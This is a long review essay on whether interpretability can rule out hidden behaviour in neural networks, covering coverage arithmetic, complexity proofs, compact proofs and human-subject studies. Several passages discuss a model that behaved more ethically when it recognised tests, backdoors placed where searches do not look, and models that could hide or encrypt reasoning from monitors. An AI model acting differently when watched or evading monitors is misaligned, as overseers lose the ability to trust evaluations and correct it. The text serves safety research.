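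None of these tests shows that looking inside a model was worth the effort. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads people to do something useful that they would not otherwise have done, and should compare it with simpler methods. It cites the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further and claims that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it.

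Nanda and colleagues describe a case that is good evidence against such a sweeping claim. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it did. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Ordinary testing had made the model look safer than it was, and access to its internals partly corrected the error. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because altering a network's activations can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to distinguish these effects from the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

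Nobody has established what score on any of these tests would be good enough. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, that running all five kinds of test could require too many resources for large studies, and that the human studies are slow and subjective. Simple arithmetic does, however, give some idea of how much coverage people would need to rule out hidden behaviour.

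### What a clean search is worth

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden mechanism, that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that a search always finds the mechanism if it is in the part examined. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the mechanism, and searching 30% of each model's computation finds it in 30 of them. The search finds nothing in the other 970 models, but 70 of those (7.2%) still have a hidden mechanism.

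| Share of the computation searched | Models with a clean result | Of these, models with a hidden mechanism | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 30% | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 905 | 5 | 0.55% |
| 99% | 901 | 1 | 0.11% |

In general, if the prior chance is p and the search covers a share c, the remaining chance is

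p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The chance falls almost in proportion to the share of the computation searched, so searching 30% and finding nothing removes only a little over a quarter of the risk. People would have to search about 99.1% to bring the chance below one in a thousand. In his essay on deceptive AI, Nanda asked whether people need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. In this example, 99.99% would leave a chance of about one in 90,000.

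Current methods seem to be a long way from figures such as 99%. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may represent a billion concepts or more. If those numbers are right and finding a feature counts as searching it, coverage was at most about 3%, which would reduce a 10% chance to 9.7%. A commenter on Nanda's essay estimated that explanations so far accounted for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they addressed, which is a different measure from the share of features found.

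The arithmetic also assumes that the search recognises every hidden mechanism it examines. If it recognises only half of them, covering 95% of the computation leaves a 5.5% chance that a hidden mechanism is present, instead of 0.55%. A search could realistically miss some, because a mechanism made of polysemantic neurons might look harmless even to somebody who examines every neuron in it.

The assumption about location matters even more. If an adversary knows which 5% the search leaves out and puts the mechanism there, the search finds nothing in any of the 1,000 models, and a clean result leaves the chance unchanged at 10%. Even if there is only a one-in-five chance that the adversary knows which 5% is left out, and the location is otherwise random, a clean search of the other 95% leaves the chance at 2.6%.

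Defenders can respond by choosing at random where to look, after the adversary has hidden the mechanism. The location is then effectively random again, and a search of 30% brings the chance back down to 7.2%. But this works only if the defenders could have looked anywhere. If their method can't detect a certain kind of mechanism, choosing at random doesn't help, and an adversary who has read the published research may know which kind that is.

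The example is too pessimistic in assuming that the hidden mechanism is in a single place, because a general tendency to deceive might leave traces in many. If it leaves five independent traces and any one would reveal it, a search of 30% of the model misses all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and a clean result reduces the chance of deception from 10% to 1.8%. Another commenter on Nanda's essay made the related argument that a sufficiently capable model that is close to aligned would either help people align its successors or deceive them, so researchers would only have to tell which was happening, without listing everything in the model. This is more plausible for a disposition that affects much of what a model does than for a backdoor deliberately made small.

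Another suggestion in the same discussion was to run only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% where a deceptive circuit might be, without having to search for the circuit. Nanda replied that he would still worry, because the understood part might consist of a long tail of rules of thumb that each make sense but have unpredictable effects in combination, and because today's readable reconstructions may carry hidden information in the exact values of their activations. His main concern was that nobody knows how to understand 99.9% of a model.

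### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should try anyway. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and gives a confusing picture. Programmers who use a proper debugger often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks seeing the mechanism would help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for instance that a model is honest and that it is scheming.

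Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than fixes found by trial and error. If engineers fix a program by switching settings until the error goes away, they can't tell when it will come back. If they know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that still applies to them. The argument seems at least as strong for security, because attackers look for the conditions under which a fix fails.

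Gao also argues that progress towards complete understanding can be measured, despite the complaint that the goal is too vague. Researchers can write down what they think a feature responds to, replace its real activations with the ones their description predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also ablate everything outside a circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also means that nobody can yet use these tests to certify a model. He acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, and he suggests starting with a model as small as GPT-1.

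A commenter on Gao's essay thought the goal was unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even if people only had to answer specific questions about a model, with plenty of time for each, the commenter argued that they could not be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would again require knowing all the detail. The commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious if people settle for answers that are only probably right.

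Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also doubt that anyone can compress the mechanisms of a very large network into terms that people can grasp. They would rather start from patterns spread across the whole network than from individual neurons and circuits. Their doubt resembles Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go, and the encyclopaedia example is again a partial answer. But the doubt is most damaging when somebody wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because they need to be sure that no other part of the network secretly changes the meaning of the part they have examined. A reader who looks up balloons in an encyclopaedia doesn't need that kind of assurance about the other entries.

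Incomplete understanding matters much less if people only want to find faults. Nanda and colleagues had worked towards reverse-engineering networks completely, but now recommend seeking partial understanding and testing it on a specific task. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model, and their most effective method used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked better than sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate technique for splitting activations into features, which the field had worked on for years.

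Nanda and colleagues think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, for several reasons. Superposition can spread features across layers as well as across neurons. Models increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, so the algorithms researchers would have to explain are far more complex. The hydra effect, in which a network compensates for disabled parts, makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Readable reconstructions also have significant errors, with no indication that these will disappear. Nanda and colleagues see some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that these will become cheap enough to replace the most capable models.

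Their experience also shows why they insist on testing understanding on tasks. They had expected a classifier built on readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. This is discouraging for security, because hostile inputs are often unfamiliar. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures such as reconstruction error, and these measures had not revealed the problem.

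Tasks can also mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail against strategic deception. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a broader objection, that scientists usually can't predict what their most important discoveries will be good for. If Newton or Darwin had pursued only work that would prove useful within ten years, they might never have started. Nanda and colleagues don't think ambitious work should stop, but they do think researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

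Much of this dispute disappears once people specify the security task. Partial understanding has already helped researchers find faults, and it may be enough for an accident inquiry. Gao's case is strongest for hidden behaviour, where a method that works for reasons nobody understands can fail without anyone noticing. One commenter on Gao's essay added that training a model against signals from its internals may teach it to hide whatever produces those signals, and thought that deeper understanding might resist this better. Another pointed out that in the worst case a model could encrypt its reasoning, so that researchers monitoring it could not read it.

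Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal between these positions. In the long run he wants a "brain scan" for AI models with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic's target was that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. As early evidence he cited an experiment in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that others had planted in a model.

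Detecting most problems is a more realistic goal than complete understanding, and also less useful against an informed attacker. A scan might find 90% of the problems that arise by accident, but an attacker who knows how the scan works will try to create one that it misses. Amodei was more ambitious about preventing misuse. He thought that people who could look inside models might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), which they can now only discover one at a time.

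Nanda doubts that either interpretability or outside testing will become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. When a commenter asked about simple detectors that had identified strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy, he said he would be shocked if such detectors could exceed 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He recommends combining many imperfect safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of problems and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. The failures may not be independent when an attacker knows both safeguards, because the attacker will look for something that gets past both.

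### What engineers and regulators ask for

Safety engineers rarely ask whether people understand a system completely. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ward and Habli designed a reusable part of such an argument for interpretability. Its top claim is that a machine-learning model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context", and three further claims have to support it:

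- The method explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.
- The explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting.
- Its format makes sense to those people.

Ward and Habli apply this to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Doctors normally work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map. Neither network is interpretable, but Ward and Habli consider the system transparent enough for the doctors who use it.

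The map helps doctors check the first network, because they may notice that the map looks wrong if the network misreads a scan. But if somebody had planted a backdoor in the second network, the map would look normal and the diagnosis would still be wrong. Doctors might catch that error by reading the map themselves, though nothing in the system's readable logic would reveal the backdoor. The argument supports the claim that doctors can follow the system, but an engineer defending the system against attackers would need separate evidence.

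Aviation regulators have also treated understanding as one source of evidence among several. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops flight-control software. Its example is a neural network that spots other aircraft. Engineers set requirements, prepare the data, train the network and test it on data it hasn't seen. They then move it to the aircraft's hardware, confirm that it still performs as well, and verify independently that they used the data correctly. EASA and Daedalean examined whether explanation methods could fill any gaps in this process. The report does not bind EASA in any future certification.

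This process can guarantee performance on new data only if that data resembles what the engineers planned for. The report therefore treats it as essential to monitor whether inputs in flight still fit the expected pattern. Monitoring is a sensible defence against fog or an unusual aircraft, but it is weaker against an attacker, who can look for an input that fools both the network and the monitor.

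The EU's AI Act covers explanation and attack in separate articles. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article specifies how much of a model's computation anyone has to understand. A developer could in principle satisfy Article 13 with clear instructions and Article 15 with testing and monitoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

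## What mathematics says about explaining networks

Mathematicians can prove how much work it takes to answer certain questions about a model and how strong a guarantee an explanation supports, but they can't say how much of a network people have to understand.

### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to explain their decisions. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. They asked three questions:

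- Smallest change: how few inputs would have to flip to reverse the decision?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- Count of completions: with some inputs fixed and the rest open, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

A small decision tree for flagging files shows what the answers look like.

- Is the file packed?
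  - Yes. Is it unsigned?
    - Yes: flag.
    - No. Does it write to another program's memory? If yes, flag; if no, pass.
  - No. Is it unsigned?
    - Yes. Does it write to another program's memory? If yes, flag; if no, pass.
    - No: pass.

If all three answers for a file are yes, the tree flags it. To find the smallest change that would let the file pass, the method starts at the bottom and labels each question with the fewest answers that must change, from there down, to reach a "pass". Both memory questions get a 1. The "unsigned" question on the packed side gets a 2, because both that answer and the one below it must change. On the other side, the "unsigned" question gets a 1, since a signature leads straight to a pass. At the top, keeping "packed" requires two changes, and changing it also requires two, one there and one below, so the smallest change is two answers. The method visits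 each question once, which makes it fast even on a huge tree.

For the same file, "packed" and "unsigned" together are a smallest sufficient reason, because the tree flags any file with both features, whether or not it writes to memory. If only "packed" is fixed, the other two features can take four combinations of values, and the tree flags the file in three of them.

Linear models are easy to explain for a different reason, which is that their inputs can be ranked by weight. A yes-or-no version of the file score could give 3 points for packing, 2 for a missing signature and 1 for writing to memory, with a threshold of 5. The same file then scores 6. Flipping the heaviest inputs first gives the smallest change that reverses the decision. Here, removing the packing lowers the score to 3, so one change is enough. The heaviest inputs also give the smallest sufficient reason, since packing and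 the missing signature reach 5 by themselves.

No such ranking works for a network with several layers, because one input can count for or against a decision depending on the others. Barceló and colleagues show that networks of ReLU neurons can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a", and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". So somebody could build a scanner that passes a malicious file only if 200 of its bits solve a logic puzzle. To find out whether any change to those bits gets the file through, an analyst has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. No known method does this quickly for every puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

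| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count of completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete problems are as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and coNP-complete problems are as hard as showing that such a puzzle has no solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions.

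### Where readable models are hard too

Questions about networks are the hardest to answer, but neither of the readable models makes every question easy. In a decision tree, the answers along a file's path always form a sufficient reason, though not necessarily the smallest. In the earlier tree, which starts with a useless question about size, the path includes two inputs, but packing alone determines the verdict. An analyst can drop inputs one at a time as long as the rest still determine the decision, but the result depends on the order. Suppose a scanner flags any file that is on a blocklist or is both unsigned and packed. If a file meets all three conditions and the analyst drops the blocklist first, two inputs remain, although the blocklist alone would have been enough.

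Counting is hard for linear models because the number of ways to reach a threshold depends on how all the weights combine. This matters less in practice. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the inputs and track how many ways there are to reach each total. A score with 5,000 yes-or-no terms worth at most 3 points each has at most 15,001 possible totals. Barceló and colleagues also show that the count can be approximated efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

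There is some mathematical support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. If the weights don't have too many digits and a conjecture in complexity theory is true, finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

All these results concern the worst case. If the usual conjectures are true, no method is fast on every model and every input, but the typical case could still be easy. Programs that solve logic puzzles often do well on large practical examples, and with only 20 binary inputs a computer can try all million or so combinations. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. This limitation matters less in security, where the person who supplies the model may have deliberately chosen a hard case.

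They also don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. For a decision tree with a million questions, a computer could almost instantly find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, but nobody could read the tree. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extend the approach from single decisions to whole models and also call a model interpretable if a computer can produce the explanation efficiently. These results show when people can expect an exact answer but don't establish whether people would understand it.

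### Finding a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies similar questions about the inside of a network. It treats a circuit as a set of neurons, and calls the circuit sufficient if it gives the network's answer when every other neuron is absent. A local circuit must do this only for particular known inputs, while a global circuit must do so for every possible input.

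Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete in the local case and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the global one. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the answer, or a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit. These problems remain hard even for shallow networks. Accepting an approximation doesn't remove the difficulty either, since no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

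Some more modest searches are easy. To find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another, researchers can check each neuron separately. They can also efficiently find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be necessary to it. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons gives the right answer, but no longer does once every neuron is ablated. If researchers ablate the neurons one after another, the answer must first change at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron ablated at that step is necessary to it. This takes at most 1,000 steps, even though there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of neurons. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

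Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods. One automated method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why some circuits include superfluous parts and why some match the network on the test data but not on other inputs. The explanation fits the results, but the proofs don't establish that it applies to any particular experiment.

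The proofs cover simple multilayer networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the difficulty also applies to any search through a transformer's individual neurons. Trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this for ordinary networks. However, training can be designed to create such structure, as with weight-sparse transformers.

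One mathematical result helps with the hydra effect. Researchers can check whether an answer stays the same under every combination of ablations in a group of neurons, as long as the group is small. A group of 20 has about a million combinations, which is manageable, but a group of 100 has about 10³⁰.

### Several explanations for one network

Even an unlimited search might not produce a single explanation. Suppose a network has to flag a file that has exactly one of two marks, a and b, and that training has given it four hidden neurons:

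h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The network flags a file when its score is 1 or more. The first two neurons detect "a without b" and "b without a", while the last two count the marks and cancel the result when there are two. Either pair gives the right verdict on all four possible files when the other pair is ablated. The pairs use different algorithms, and comparing outputs can't show that only one of them is the real explanation. The second pair can even be described in two ways, because h₃ could stand for the number of marks or for "at least one mark".

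Someone who found only the first circuit would predict every decision correctly but would be wrong about how to remove the behaviour. Ablating h₁ and h₂ in the full network doesn't stop it because the other pair takes over, so a backdoor that worked this way would remain.

Researchers have met the same problem in language models. The same behaviour can yield several distinct circuits, depending on how researchers carry out the analysis, including what they count as the smallest unit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. Methods that search a network for a proposed algorithm also can't find one that nobody thought to propose. Researchers usually can't count the rival explanations either, since Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting sufficient circuits is #P-complete.

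### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Rival explanations may still differ in how much they allow someone to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. They judged each proof by its length, meaning the amount of computation it takes, and by how close its guarantee comes to the network's true accuracy. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, while running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to skip most of the inputs and still guarantee a value close to the true accuracy.

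Gross and colleagues tested this on a small task. A transformer with one layer and one attention head reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. They trained 151 such models, which were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. If the sequence is 10, 12, 11, 9, the 12 gets about 71% of the attention, the 11 about 21%, the 10 about 6% and the 9 about 2%, so the model outputs 12. A sequence such as 11, 12, 11, 11 is closer, because the 12 gets only about 53% and the three 11s share the rest. The order hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues ablated the part of the attention that depends on position, the average accuracy stayed almost the same.

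An explanation like this shortens the proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would do alone. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role in attention) and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Their shorter, sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking these combinations one by one.

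| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to check everything, and it guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. A wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

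This caution also blocks proofs about larger models. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation leaves out 100 small terms that can each add or subtract 0.2. If the terms are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be around 2. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 20, which is enough to reverse the answer, so it guarantees nothing even if the model almost never makes a mistake. Gross and colleagues had this problem even though the main pattern in their models' attention was about 620 times stronger than the next. In a network with many parts, the worst cases compound, which they regard as a key challenge for the approach. If large networks have no short description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected, there may be no short proofs about them.

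A proof also requires an exact statement of what the model should do. Such a statement is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for "never deceives the user". The guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. The cubic proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy, so the model could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 sequences.

### Three explanations of how networks combine shuffles

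Proofs have helped settle one disagreement between explanations. Several teams studied networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be carried out one after another and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, and mathematicians have a complete theory of the task.

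*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their shuffles. The proposal seemed natural because networks are good at multiplying and adding. Every representation is made up of irreducible representations, which can't be divided further.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) also reported the irreducible representations, but found that the neurons responded to particular families of shuffles, called cosets. One such family contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. Stander and colleagues argued that the network solves the task by identifying which families contain the answer. They also warned that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly,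 and this warning turned out to apply to the mechanism they had proposed.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. For five cards, the networks learn sets of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices of the representation simply swap these vectors around. To score a possible answer z for the shuffles x and y, a circuit in the network computes approximately

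score(z) = − Σ (b · Mb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

The sum runs over all pairs b and b′ of the five vectors, and a is a fixed direction. M is the matrix for the shuffle that remains after undoing x and y from z. If z is correct, no shuffle remains and M is the identity matrix.

With five evenly spaced vectors of length 1, the product of a vector with itself is 1, and its product with any other is −1/4. The ReLU term acts as a weight that is zero when b and b′ are the same vector. So for the right answer, every pair with nonzero weight adds a quarter of that weight to the score. For a wrong answer, M moves some of the vectors onto others, and at least one pair with nonzero weight subtracts its full weight instead (as long as a distinguishes all five vectors). The right answer therefore always gets the highest score.

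Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models they trained on shuffles of five cards. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This is strong evidence for the third explanation, although somebody else might find a better way to build a proof from the first two. For the other 55% of models, the guarantee was weaker than 95%, so the explanation may be incomplete there as well.

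*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) continues this work by examining whether a network trained on an arbitrary finite group learns the group's irreducible representations, and how it organises the structure within them. If two careful teams could miss part of the mechanism in a network this small, a plausible circuit in a large language model deserves at least as much doubt as their explanations.

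### What "adequate" can mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. These two standards differ greatly for security. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently, even with full access to the model. Unlike the worst-case results, this doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of network, because an attacker can create such backdoors on purpose.

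So anyone who calls their understanding of a model adequate has to say which question it answers, for which inputs, and who might have tampered with the model. "Adequate" can't mean that an expert could rule out hidden behaviour in any network, from any source, by studying its weights. A company that controlled the training can make a stronger claim than one that downloaded the weights, even if both have studied the network equally well.

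Buyers could also ask the supplier for a proof, which may be much easier to check than to find. The checking program that Wu and colleagues describe never overstates a model's accuracy, even if the explanation it receives is false, so the buyer wouldn't have to trust the supplier's account of the mechanism. But the proof would have to cover every input an attacker could choose, and even the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers averaged about 13,000 wrong answers.

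## Experiments with people

To find out what people understand about a model, researchers have to give it to them and measure what they can do with it, because a proof about a model holds whether or not anyone understands the model.

### Predicting, following and correcting a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and registered their hypotheses before running each of four experiments. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model was

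price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and almost always the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model differed, with some people seeing its formula and others a black box, and with the model using either two of the facts or all eight. After ten practice apartments with real prices, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model.

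Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's output only when the formula was short. The group with the two-input formula predicted most accurately. The group with the eight-input formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Lipton's worry about size therefore applies to models far smaller than a file score with 5,000 terms, at least when people work quickly and in their heads.

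The formula didn't help people decide when to follow the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the two-input formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people with the eight-input black box. Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model. People with the formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, but the difference in confidence disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

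The formula also made people worse at catching the model's biggest mistake. One of the last two apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula priced it at $1,516,000. In both experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than people who didn't. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it has no true price, but few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home. The other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model estimated the sale price more accurately than people with one, and seeing the model's formula made estimates worse.

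A further experiment with 1,000 people suggested a reason. This time participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and could then revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The short formula didn't significantly change this weight, but it no longer made people worse at correcting the model. Perhaps they had noticed the odd apartments while making their own estimates, before the formula could distract them.

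To test this, the researchers ran an experiment with another 800 people and showed some of them a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one. This is good evidence that the formula drew attention away from the apartment, although the message also told people which cases to doubt. In ordinary use, something else would have to give the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest a second model that detects unusual cases, but an attacker could try to evade that model as well.

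The researchers had devised the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula. They could see that it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and they say this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. So the same formula helped people looking for failures in advance but hindered people judging one apartment at a time. If this holds more widely, security teams should give readable models to testers before deployment, and shouldn't expect much from staff who review individual decisions.

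### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

A model can be complicated in ways other than having many inputs. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity using sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, having excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether changing one input would affect whether a recommendation was right.

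New concepts, which the rules define and name for later use, slowed readers most. In a file scanner, for example, the rules might define "hidden code" as "packed or encrypted" and use that name in later rules. Each extra concept added about six seconds to an answer, and going from one to five added roughly 20 seconds. Longer rules added at most about 10 seconds, and repeating a condition in several rules added no more than a few seconds. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out every time than when they named it once and reused the name.

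This is awkward for models that depend on named concepts, though people already know concepts like "wing colour", whereas the aliens' concepts were new to everyone. It also suggests a change to methods like CORELS, which found the three-rule list for predicting arrests by adding a fixed penalty for each rule. An extra line slowed Lage and colleagues' readers by only about a second, so penalising new concepts might keep a model more readable than penalising extra rules.

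None of these kinds of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. However, the analysis included only people who had already shown they could do the task, and the instructions put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would mostly make people slower. Accuracy did vary by question, and people made the most mistakes when they had to work out the effect of changing an input. Räz considers predicting such effects one of the main signs that someone grasps a function, so participants were weakest at something close to what he means by understanding.

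### Checking a rule for every case

Lage and colleagues asked participants about one case at a time. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check formal specifications, which state exactly what a system must do in every case.

Sixty-two people each received 30 problems. Every problem showed the start of a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must always or eventually happen. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet the specification or some plans that met it would lose.

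The made-up specification "At some point the robot is at the flag, and at some point it is at home" shows the difficulty. A robot that starts at home can satisfy it by walking to the flag and staying there, even though the specification sounds like a description of winning, which requires the robot to fetch the flag and bring it back.

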